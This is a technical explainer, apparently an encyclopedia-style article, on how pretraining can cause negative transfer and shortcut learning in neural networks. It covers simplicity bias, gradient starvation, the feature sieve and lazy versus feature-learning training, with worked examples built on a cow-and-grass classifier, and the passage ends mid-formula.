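# How pretraining can slow or misdirect later learning

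## What pretraining gives a model, and how it can get in the way

Pretraining is the first, long stage of training a neural network, which uses broad data and comes before training for any particular task. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. An image network may pretrain on a million photographs sorted into a thousand categories. A language model pretrains by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, and it is called a base model until it is trained to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a narrower task or behaviour, usually with far fewer examples.

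The alternative to pretraining is to set the weights to random values and train only on the new task's examples. A pretrained network generally does better than one trained this way. In some cases, however, it learns the new task more slowly, ends with a higher error, or learns a rule its designers did not want. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) traces this observation to Rosenstein and colleagues, whose experiments showed that an earlier task can hurt performance on a later one if the two are too different.

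### Cows and grass

Suppose an engineer wants a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a cow. The network passes the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of the photograph. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally and can use for its output, such as the outline of a cow or the presence of grass. Pretraining on general photographs supplies many such features. The engineer then adds a new final layer, which weighs the features and outputs "cow" or "no cow". With a few hundred labelled photographs, she can freeze the earlier layers and train only the new one, or she can fine-tune all the weights.

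In her photographs, every cow stands on grass, and the photographs without cows have no grass, so two rules fit the labels perfectly. One uses the animal's outline, which is the intended feature, the one the designers want the model to rely on. The other uses grass, which is a shortcut feature because it agrees with the intended feature in training but not in general. The example is based on real failures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It identified a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" and did not return "cow".

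More photographs of the same kind would not help the engineer. Training changes the weights in response to errors, and both rules make the same predictions on every picture she has, so the labels favour neither. An ordinary test set would not distinguish the rules either, because it is a random sample from the same collection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or a count of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects to other corners, which showed that it had learned location.

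Which rule a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In the demonstration, the network's design was enough to make the difference. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut. The training objective, the optimisation method and neural networks' general tendency to favour simple features, known as simplicity bias, also contribute. Pretraining contributes too, because it determines which features are already there when the new task begins. If grass is easy to read from the pretrained representation and the outline of a cow is not, a small adjustment to the final layer produces the grass rule, while the intended rule requires larger changes.

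Image models have continued to depend on background through several generations. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Every model lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, with a drop of roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related backgrounds. When the object was removed, six representative models still picked the right category out of a thousand for 13% of the pictures on average.

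A shortcut such as relying on the background may cause few of an image model's errors until conditions change, though. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions, and could attribute only 9% of its errors on ordinary photographs to the background. But its accuracy fell by about 24 points on pictures they generated of the same kinds of object in many different settings.

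### Comparing with a random start

None of these results shows that pretraining did any damage. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras, and its error was 19% at the camera locations in the training set and 41% at new ones. Their network was pretrained on general photographs, but they didn't train another from random weights for comparison, so we can't tell whether pretraining widened or narrowed the gap.

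Negative transfer is the name for a worse result on the target task with earlier training than without it. As a formula:

*gap = (target error after pretraining) − (target error from a random start)*

A positive gap is negative transfer, provided both networks have the same design, the same target data and the same amount of training on that data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) generalized this definition in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* and explained why the baseline has to be the same algorithm without the earlier data. If the baseline were the best conceivable method, a poor algorithm would show negative transfer even if it didn't use the earlier data.

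The sign of the gap can change with the amount of target data. Here are some invented numbers for the cow classifier:

| Labelled photographs | Error after pretraining | Error from a random start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 40% | −25 points |
| 10,000 | 9% | 10% | −1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 5% | +2 points |

With 200 photographs, the randomly started network has too little data to learn useful features, so almost any feature the pretrained network already has is an advantage. A million photographs will include cows on sand and meadows with no cow. From these the randomly started network learns a good outline feature, while the pretrained network, in this made-up case, still relies a little on grass. Compared with a random start, the same pretrained weights therefore help in the first row and hurt in the last.

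Wang and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind. They took product photographs from Amazon as the earlier data, corrupted a large share of the images and labels, and used them to help classify pictures from a single-lens reflex camera. With no labels for the camera pictures, the corrupted data raised accuracy by 17 points. With labels for 10% of them it cost about 1 point, and with labels for half it cost 19. (The method trained on both sets together, and both arms began from an already pretrained network, so the figures concern the extra data and not pretraining as such.)

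*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) gives exact formulas for the error with and without pretraining in networks that compute only linear functions of their input. Each task is a direction in the space of inputs, and θ is the angle between the pretraining and target directions. Pretraining collapses the network's features onto the single direction that the first task needed. If those features are frozen and only the last layer is retrained, the error in large networks is sin²θ, however much target data is added, because the frozen features cannot express the rest of the target. Training from a random start instead gives an error of σ²/(γ − 1) once γ exceeds 1, where σ is the noise in the labels and γ is the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions. This error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

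Errors here are scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. For an angle of 30 degrees and σ = 0.2, with half as many examples as dimensions, the formulas give an error of 0.25 for frozen features and 0.54 for a random start. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the error is still 0.25 for frozen features but falls to 0.04 for a random start. The two errors are equal at about 1.16 examples per dimension.

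When all the weights are fine-tuned instead, the error with few examples drops to 0.17, lower than either alternative, and the error with many examples exactly equals that of the random start. In this model, negative transfer still occurs with full fine-tuning, but only when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the two tasks lie more than 60 degrees apart, so with plentiful data pretraining does harm only if the features are frozen. Whether this holds for real networks is an empirical question, and some pretrained weights seem to adapt less well to plentiful data than a random start would, a condition called ossification. The formulas also describe only the end of training, so they cannot show how long training took.

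### Slower, worse, or different

Time is one of three things that can go wrong, and each needs its own measurement.

Learning is slower if a pretrained network needs more training than one trained from scratch to reach the same error. Comparing the two networks' learning curves, which plot error against training steps, shows the difference. The curves may eventually meet, in which case pretraining delayed learning but did not raise the final error.

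A lower final result means that the pretrained network still has a higher test error than the other network after both have stopped improving. An experimenter who stops training too early can easily mistake slow learning for a lower final result.

The remaining harm may not show up in either measurement. Two cow classifiers may learn at the same speed and make no errors on training or ordinary test photographs, even though one relies on outlines and the other on grass. Telling them apart requires pictures that have one feature without the other, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. If pretraining caused this difference, the gap in the formula above would be zero on the ordinary test set and large on the beach pictures.

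Further pretraining can speed up fine-tuning without improving final accuracy. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), networks pretrained on general photographs and then on wildlife pictures from the Serengeti needed fewer passes through the data to fine-tune than networks pretrained on the general photographs alone, but they were no more accurate in the end.

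### The usual case

Pretraining usually helps, and it tends to help most when target data is scarce. Natsume, Yun and Yeo (2026) tested this in *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning*, using satellite radar images, which are abundant but laborious to label. They pretrained a network to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images, then fine-tuned it and an identical network with random starting weights on four mapping tasks. The pretrained network did better on every task at every amount of labelled data. On a land-cover task, it reached 80% accuracy with 5% of the labels, against 67% for the other network, and 88% against 83% with all the labels. On three of the four tasks, however, its advantage peaked at 5% or 10% of the labels and was smaller at 1%, perhaps because a classifier needs a certain number of examples to use even good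 features.

Pretraining usually helps most when labelled data is scarce, but there are exceptions. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models of brain-wave recordings with the same architectures trained from scratch. Pretraining improved both early learning and final performance, and the gains grew with the amount of labelled data.

Pretraining can also help with data very different from the original data. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) trained a model to classify small photographs into 100 categories, starting from the weights of GPT-2, a language model. It reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% when starting from random weights, and it learned faster.

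*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) uses an example to explain why a network can be useful for a task it never trained on. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs. Bob keeps everything but the last layer and uses it to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and this works very well. If dogs appear outdoors more often than cats do, Alice has already solved part of Bob's problem. In experiments with pairs of digits side by side, Alice's labels concerned the left digit and Bob's the right, and Bob's accuracy rose steadily with the correlation between the two sets of labels. In the simplest linear version with no correlation, Alice's training removed Bob's feature entirely, so he could do no better than guess. Deeper networks kept enough of the feature for Bob to beat chance, even when the weights attached to his half of the picture started at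 zero, because Alice's training changed those weights slightly.

### Present or used

Testing a classifier on a photograph of a cow on a beach shows which feature decides its output. If the classifier fails, the test does not show whether the network never learned the cow's outline or learned it but does not use it. The remedy may differ, because a feature the network has already learned may need only a new final layer.

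The standard tool for this is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, runs a set of photographs through it and records the representation of each one. She then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in each representation to predict a property, such as whether a cow's outline appears, and checks the predictions on new photographs. If they are accurate, the property is linearly decodable from the representation.

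Even before we ask whether a model uses a feature, a probe can mislead us about whether the feature is there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for cow outlines fitted on the engineer's original photographs might well detect grass instead. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a feature may also be present when a linear probe fails, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

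Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires removing it from the representation and checking whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ran this test on a language model, using a probe for true and false statements. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for randomly chosen features. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models given the task of counting objects, some middle-layer representations influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them.

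The background tests include a case where a model has a feature but does not fully use it. Bersch and colleagues examined one of their models, which divides a picture into patches and then combines them into a single answer. In some of its errors, many of the individual patches pointed to the correct object. Using the patches to re-rank the model's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed, without retraining.

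## Networks that learn only the simplest feature

A network that starts from random weights can make the same mistake as the cow classifier, so the mistake does not require pretraining. Simplicity bias can make a network neglect a complex feature that predicts just as well as a simpler one, and any effect of pretraining is in addition to this bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data in which they could state exactly how simple each feature was.

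### Slabs and joined images

Suppose a single number describes each example. If every positive example lies above zero and every negative example lies below it, a single cut at zero separates the classes, and the feature is linear. If the classes alternate along the number line in five bands, or slabs, a classifier needs four cuts. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if it needs fewer cuts.

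The main artificial dataset gave each example 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two labels, while the range of each of the other 49 was divided into five slabs, with the labels alternating from one slab to the next. Any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. Another version used pictures that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so a network could use either half of the picture to predict the label.

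To find out which feature a trained network relied on, the researchers scrambled one feature at a time. In each test example, they replaced the feature's value with its value from another randomly chosen example and left everything else unchanged, so the scrambled feature carried no information about the label. They then measured how well the network's outputs still separated the two classes, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

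Scrambling the linear number reduced the score to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab numbers left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's confidence. The result was the same for three types of network, and also with 249 complex features and one simple one. On the joined pictures, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit.

The networks could learn the features they had neglected. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear number and trained on the same amount of data, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. One of the image networks reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to distinguish cars from trucks.

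Networks learn the simplest feature partly because its weights start growing sooner. Shah and colleagues proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a three-slab feature, that training raises the weights on the linear number while the weights on the slab number stay close to their random starting values. In the three-slab feature, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and +1. A larger weight on this number helps with the examples at +1 and hurts with those at −1, so the two effects nearly cancel early in training. The linear number has no such cancellation, so its weights grow from the first step.

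### How one feature starves another

The network learns the simplest feature first, but that alone doesn't explain why it never learns the slabs. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) described a mechanism for this and named it gradient starvation. Training follows the gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the error fastest.

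Take a positive example to which the network gives a score *s*, where a higher score means more confidence in the right answer. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the example's contribution to every weight change is multiplied by

*1 / (1 + eˢ)*

At the start, the score is about 0 and the factor is about 0.5. If the simple feature then raises the score to 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence, the factor falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. This smaller factor applies to all the weights, including those that would have encoded the complex feature, so the network learns almost nothing more from the example.

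Tachet des Combes and colleagues calculated the effect for a class in which every example has one feature and only 10% also have another. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either is enough to identify an example. If training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about the common feature, its confidence in an example with only the rare feature is at most 72%. They also trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened every dog and darkened every cat. Its accuracy was 100% on new photographs altered in the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is below chance.

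Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed that a small change in the data can make a network learn only the simplest feature. They trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points, which it could separate only with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Then they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary.

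Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. The penalty limits the network's response to the dominant feature, which lets it learn other features too. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network still learned the colour, but it made less confident predictions from it and also learned the shapes. However, they chose the strength of the penalty using the test conditions, which an engineer could not do without knowing what will change.

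Some networks eventually learn the neglected feature, as one might expect because the factor in the formula never reaches zero. For a small linear network, the delay can be calculated. But *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proved that the neglect can be permanent. The theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in the feature-learning regime, where the network's internal features change. Under certain conditions on the data, if one feature is linear and training converges, the final network depends on that feature alone, no matter how many complex features would also separate the classes. In the terms used earlier, the network has learned a different rule, and more training will not correct it.

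Morwani and colleagues also tested for this bias in photographs. They froze a pretrained image network, which computes 2,048 numbers for each picture, and trained a small network on those numbers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The small network's answers depended almost entirely on three directions in the space of those numbers. Swapping everything else between pictures lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%, yet a new network trained without those three directions still did well. Rich pretrained features therefore don't remove the bias, because the layers trained on top may use only a few of them.

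### Predictive and available

Shah and colleagues also tested a case where the simple feature predicted the label less well than the complex ones. They blurred the linear number so that it could give the right label only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-slab numbers that always gave the right label. The networks still relied on the linear number alone, so they got about 5% of examples wrong even on ordinary test data. Without the linear number, they reached 100% accuracy.

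In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built data from two features and varied availability by making one feature's signal larger or by passing a feature through nonlinear transformations that the network had to undo. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of a shortcut if it is informative.

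When two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times larger than the intended feature's, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut, even though it was right 85% of the time and the intended feature was right 90% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in networks that computed only linear functions.

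For wide two-layer networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network leans towards whichever feature has the larger value of

*a × μ*

where *a* is the size of the feature's signal and *μ* measures how far apart the feature puts the two classes, relative to its spread. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. By this rule the less reliable feature wins once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as large. The rule gives the direction of the preference and not its strength.

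In a photograph, a feature that covers more pixels has a larger signal. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and the network favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable of the two. With birds on land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the "wrong" setting. The grass in the engineer's photographs also has a larger signal than the cow because it covers more pixels.

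Predictivity depends on the new task's data, so pretraining can change only a feature's availability. But the two are hard to measure separately in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose when the researchers strengthened its correlation with the true label.

### Counting bits

The amount of training data matters too, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account that includes it. Suppose you want to send all the training labels to someone who already has the pictures. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections where the rule is wrong or uncertain. For *N* labels the cost is

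*total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × bits of correction per label*

According to Marty and colleagues, a network tends to learn the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting those that describe the rule and those that correct its errors. A complex feature is worth adopting once it saves more bits on corrections than it adds to the description. The researchers estimate the description's length from how quickly a network learns the rule, with more errors on new labels during learning indicating a longer description.

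The networks had to classify handwritten digits as below five or as five and higher, and were meant to do so by the digit's shape. The pictures came from two sources with opposite colour codes, so red meant a high digit in one and a low digit in the other. When one source supplied more pictures than the other, colour alone could predict the label fairly well. A watermark at the edge of each picture identified its source, so watermark and colour together determined the label exactly. But using the watermark required memorising many arbitrary patterns, which would not help with pictures from a new source.

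This example uses invented description lengths. Colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and needs 0.81 bits of correction per label. Shape predicts it correctly 85% of the time, because some labels are wrong, and needs 0.61 bits. Watermark and colour together need no correction.

| Training labels | Colour (20 bits to describe) | Shape (400 bits) | Watermark and colour (5,000 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
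| 500 | 426 | 705 | 5,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,265 | 2,839 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 16,246 | 12,597 | 5,000 |

With 500 labels, colour has the lowest total in bits. Shape takes 380 more bits to describe but saves 0.20 bits per label, so its total drops below colour's at about 1,890 labels. Above about 7,540 labels, the watermark rule has a lower total than shape. The network therefore uses shape, the intended feature, only between those two points, and relies on an unreliable cue when it has fewer or more labels.

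Marty and colleagues tested the two switches in separate experiments, training small networks from random weights on datasets of many sizes. They shuffled one feature at a time to see which one the network was using. Across all settings, the dataset size at which a network switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas in the theory they drop one feature and adopt the next all at once. The networks and images were also small, because estimating the description lengths requires training many networks.

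This account fits Shah and colleagues' main result. When both features predict perfectly, neither needs corrections, so the simpler rule takes fewer bits in total, however much data there is. Their blurred feature is harder to explain. It leaves 0.1 bits of correction per label, so with enough data the networks should have switched to the slabs, but they didn't. Perhaps the dataset was too small for the switch, even though it was large enough for the networks to learn the slabs in isolation. Or perhaps gradient descent, the step-by-step training method, does not always find the rule that takes the fewest bits.

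Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by supplying part of a rule's description in advance, so that a network can learn a complex but reliable rule from less data. They did not test this. In the invented example, pretraining that shortened the description of the shape rule from 400 bits to 100 would make the network switch from colour to shape at about 400 labels instead of 1,890. But pretraining could also shorten the description of the wrong rule. If it shortened the watermark rule from 5,000 bits to 1,000, the network would switch from colour straight to the watermark at about 1,210 labels, because shape would never give the shortest total description.

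### When the simple feature settles only part of the question

Networks still use complex features where the simple one leaves errors. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) joined digits to photographs, as Shah and colleagues had done, but used four labels: car, truck, cat and dog. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and another digit only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two labels, and the network had to use the photograph to choose between them.

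Du then tested the network on pictures that combined digits and photographs freely. When the digit was 1, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time. It labeled 99% of the dogs in these pictures as cats. Overall, it gave the right label for only 49% of the pictures, but it correctly distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, nearly as often as a network trained on the photographs alone.

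Gradient starvation would explain this pattern. The digit doesn't distinguish cars from cats, so the network keeps making errors on those examples and learns the features that separate vehicles from animals. It gets little gradient for learning what separates cats from dogs, because the digit already distinguishes them in training.

Du also retrained the last layer on freely combined pictures, which raised accuracy from 49% to 68%. The network trained on photographs alone reached 88%. The final representation therefore contained some of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, but the original last layer did not use it. The rest was either missing from the representation or in a form the last layer could not use. Du's datasets were artificial, and this distinction may be less clear in ordinary photographs. Image models pretrained by comparing pictures can also leave out features in this way,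 which is called feature suppression.

### The feature sieve

Shah and colleagues tried two common ways of making networks more reliable, averaging several independently trained networks and training on inputs altered to cause errors, but the networks still didn't use the slabs. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, tried removing the simple feature during training without first specifying what it was.

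The feature sieve is a training method based on the assumption that a network computes simple features in its early layers. A small helper network, attached partway up, learns to predict the label from the representation at that point, and it can use only features that are already easy to read there. At regular intervals, the helper is frozen and the layers below it are changed until it gives every class equal probability, which erases the features it was using. The main network then has to find other features to reduce its error. Attaching the helper higher up, or giving it more layers, lets the sieve remove features that are more complex.

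On digits coloured red or green, the sieve worked almost completely. With the colour scrambled, a normally trained network scored 57% and one trained with the sieve scored 99.5%. On the joined digits and photographs, the sieve removed the digit feature from the network, but the network learned little to replace it. With the digit scrambled, it scored 62%, compared with 58% for a normally trained network. In both tests, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using validation data in which they had scrambled the unwanted feature.

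The results on real photographs were better. In one benchmark, the model must identify the activity in a picture, and the test pictures change the usual background, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. Accuracy rose from 35% to 66% with settings chosen using ordinary training pictures, and from 52% to 72% with settings chosen using some of the test pictures. On faces whose hair colour went against the usual association with gender, accuracy rose from 53% to 88%. On photographs selected because standard image models misclassify them, it rose from 25% to 40%.

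All the networks in the photograph tests started from pretrained weights. The sieve may have worked in those tests mainly by removing the shortcut, so that the network used features it had already learned in pretraining. The joined pictures are a harder test of whether the sieve can make a network learn a neglected feature, and the gain on them was only four points.

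## A small linear network in which the delay can be calculated

Suppose pretraining has made a shortcut strong, but the new task's data contain some evidence against it. In a very small network, we can calculate how long training takes to find the intended feature. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers and does not model a real system.

The network receives two numbers for each photograph. The number *c* measures the cow's outline and is the intended feature, while *s* measures the grass and is the shortcut. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation in the training data is *r*. The target is *c* itself, and the network's output is

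*w_c c + w_s s*

The right solution is therefore *w_c* = 1 and *w_s* = 0. The network has two layers, and each weight is the product of two equal parameters, one per layer, so *w_c = a × a*.

Training reduces half the average squared error. A small increase in *w_c* lowers this error at a rate of 1 − *w_c* − *r w_s*. But training changes the parameters and not the weight itself, and the effect of changing the parameter in one layer is multiplied by the parameter in the other. Each copy of *a* therefore grows at a rate of *a* (1 − *w_c* − *r w_s*). Since *w_c* is the square of *a*, it follows that

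*dw_c/dt = 2 w_c (1 − w_c − r w_s)*

where *t* is training time. The same steps for the shortcut give

*dw_s/dt = 2 w_s (r − r w_c − w_s)*

The factor of 2*w_c* makes the weight's growth rate proportional to its current size, so a weight near zero grows slowly at first. The bracket measures how much using *c* could still reduce the error. It shrinks as the shortcut's weight rises, which is a simple form of gradient starvation.

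If pretraining leaves *w_s* large and *w_c* at 0.001, the shortcut's weight soon settles near *r*, the best value it can have while the outline contributes almost nothing. The bracket is then about 1 − *r*², so *w_c* grows at a rate of 2(1 − *r*²) instead of 2. For *r* = 0.9, the rate is 0.38, and *w_c* takes ln(100)/0.38 ≈ 12.1 time units to grow a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, instead of ln(100)/2 ≈ 2.3. A network that starts with both weights at 0.001 takes about 2.4, because its shortcut is also weak at first.

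| Correlation *r* | Growth rate of *w_c* | Time from 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 12.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 116 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

When the correlation *r* is below 1, the network learns the outline after a finite delay. At *r* = 1, the shortcut removes all the training error, so *w_c* stops growing. Whether the same starting weights slow learning or lead to a permanently wrong solution therefore depends only on the new data.

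With *r* = 0.9, the average squared error stays near 0.19 while *w_c* is still tiny. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. If an engineer stopped training after five time units and then used the network where grass and cows were unrelated, its error would be 1.81, worse than always outputting zero.

The shortcut also takes a long time to disappear. Once *w_c* is close to 1, the equations reduce to *dw_s/dt* = −2(1 − *r*²)*w_s*², so the shortcut's weight shrinks more and more slowly. At *r* = 0.9, the weight takes about 237 time units to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

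### Lazy and feature-learning training

The slow start comes from having two layers. With a single parameter for each feature, *w_c* would grow at a rate of 1 − *w_c* − *r w_s*, without the factor that slows the growth of small weights. Starting from zero with the shortcut at 0.9, *w_c* would pass 0.1 after 0.7 time units, but it would still need more than 22 to reach 0.9 because the features are strongly correlated.

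A two-layer network can behave like this single-layer one if its parameters start out large. If each weight is a difference, *a*² − *b*², with *a* and *b* both starting at 10, the weight starts at 0, and training has to change each parameter by only 0.25% to bring the weight to 1. The factor that sets the speed of learning, 2(*a*² + *b*²), stays close to 400 for every feature throughout training. This is the lazy regime, in which a network reweights the features it has and hardly changes them. In the feature-learning regime, the parameters start small, and training changes them by large factors, which changes the features too.

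A lazy network may fit its training examples using features that don't suit the task, and learn better ones much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) used this to explain grokking, in which a network's training error falls early but its test error falls only after much more training. Earlier explanations relied on the weights shrinking during training, often because of a penalty on large weights. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without this penalty, in networks whose weights grew.

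The main example was a two-layer network learning the square of one hidden direction in its input. Its initial features made linear functions easy to fit and squares hard. With *D* input dimensions, a lazy network, which keeps roughly its initial features, needs on the order of *D*² examples to learn such a square, while a network that learns new features can do so with on the order of *D*. Grokking appeared when the number of training examples was between these two amounts. The network first fitted the examples partly with a linear function, which raised its test error, and only later turned its weights towards the hidden direction.

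Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with two settings. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant made training lazier and the delay longer, while a small constant removed the delay. Making the initial features less suited to squares also lengthened the delay, but those networks ended with a lower test error because they had to learn better features. Changing the output constant also removed grokking on handwritten digits and in a small Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that was learning to add numbers and keep the remainder after division.

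All these networks started from random weights, so the experiments don't show that pretraining causes grokking. The training curves also differ from those in the cow example, where the training error stays at 0.19 during the delay. In grokking the training error is already low, so the training curve gives even less indication that the network has more to learn.

### What fine-tuning reuses

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out when a pretrained network stays lazy and when it learns new features. They studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own weight built from products of two parameters, as in the cow example. After pretraining, they kept the first layer's parameters, balanced them so that the output started at zero, and replaced the last layer's, so the network kept its features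 but lost the rule it had learned from them.

With fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues proved that training picks the set with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty on each feature depends on

*(first-layer parameter after pretraining)² + (new last-layer parameter)²*

The larger this sum is for a feature, the smaller the penalty for a given weight on that feature. If the sum is large compared with the weight the feature needs, training is lazy and the penalty grows roughly as the square of the weight. If the sum is small, the penalty is closer to the weight's absolute value, which favours solutions with few features.

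Three choices of scale determine the head start. The overall scale before pretraining and the scale of the new last layer affect all features, so large values outweigh what pretraining learned. The balance between the layers before pretraining determines how much of each learned weight ends up in the first layer, which is kept for fine-tuning. Together these choices produce four regimes, which Anguita and colleagues compared on tasks that shared none, some or all of the pretraining task's features.

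| Regime | Scales that produce it | Solutions it favours | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, independent of pretraining | First layer much smaller than the last before pretraining; new last layer near zero | Few features, old or new | No shared features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small overall scale; first layer larger than the last | Old features, with little change | The same features |
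| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large overall scale or large new last layer | Small weights on many features | None of the three tasks |
| Feature learning, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate balance between the layers | Few features, mostly old | A subset of the old features |

In the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, the penalty on a feature approaches its new weight squared, divided by the size of its pretrained weight. If pretraining gave grass a weight of 1 and the cow's outline a weight of 0.01, the penalty for using the outline would be 100 times the penalty for using grass equally strongly. Fine-tuning would then tend to rely on grass wherever either feature could fit the data.

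No choice of scales gives both the strongest preference for old features and the strongest preference for few features. A strongly learned feature gets its advantage from a large first-layer parameter, but that parameter also makes training on the feature lazy. The best compromise depends on how well pretraining went and on how much the tasks share, which an engineer may not know in advance. If pretraining had too little data to learn its own task, smaller first-layer parameters could help even when the two tasks used the same features, because they let fine-tuning correct those features.

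To see whether the scale of the weights matters in larger networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image network on 98 of the 100 categories in a standard set of small photographs and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of categories. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while a larger overall scale reduced it. Shrinking the last layer's weights before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. Smaller weights in the earlier layers still helped with a different optimisation method, with a 60/40 split of the categories and with house-number photographs as the new task. In a small Transformer trained on remainder arithmetic, smaller initial weights in the input layer also generally helped.

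These experiments support the practical advice about scale more strongly than they support the full theory. Results did not always improve steadily as the early layers got smaller, although the exceptions were not statistically significant. The experiments also did not control how many features the old and new image tasks shared, so they could not test which regime suits which task.

### When a random start wins

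The delay in the cow example ends because the training data determine both weights. With too few examples, the pretrained weights can also worsen the final result. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the data don't constrain the weights in some directions of the input space. A network that starts with tiny random weights ends with almost no weight in those directions, while a fine-tuned network keeps its pretrained weights there. This explains the 60-degree threshold that Tahir and colleagues found for full fine-tuning.

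As before, γ is the number of examples per dimension and θ is the angle between the tasks. Without noise in the labels, and with γ below 1, the errors are

*random start: 1 − γ*

*fine-tuned: (1 − γ)(2 − 2 cos θ)*

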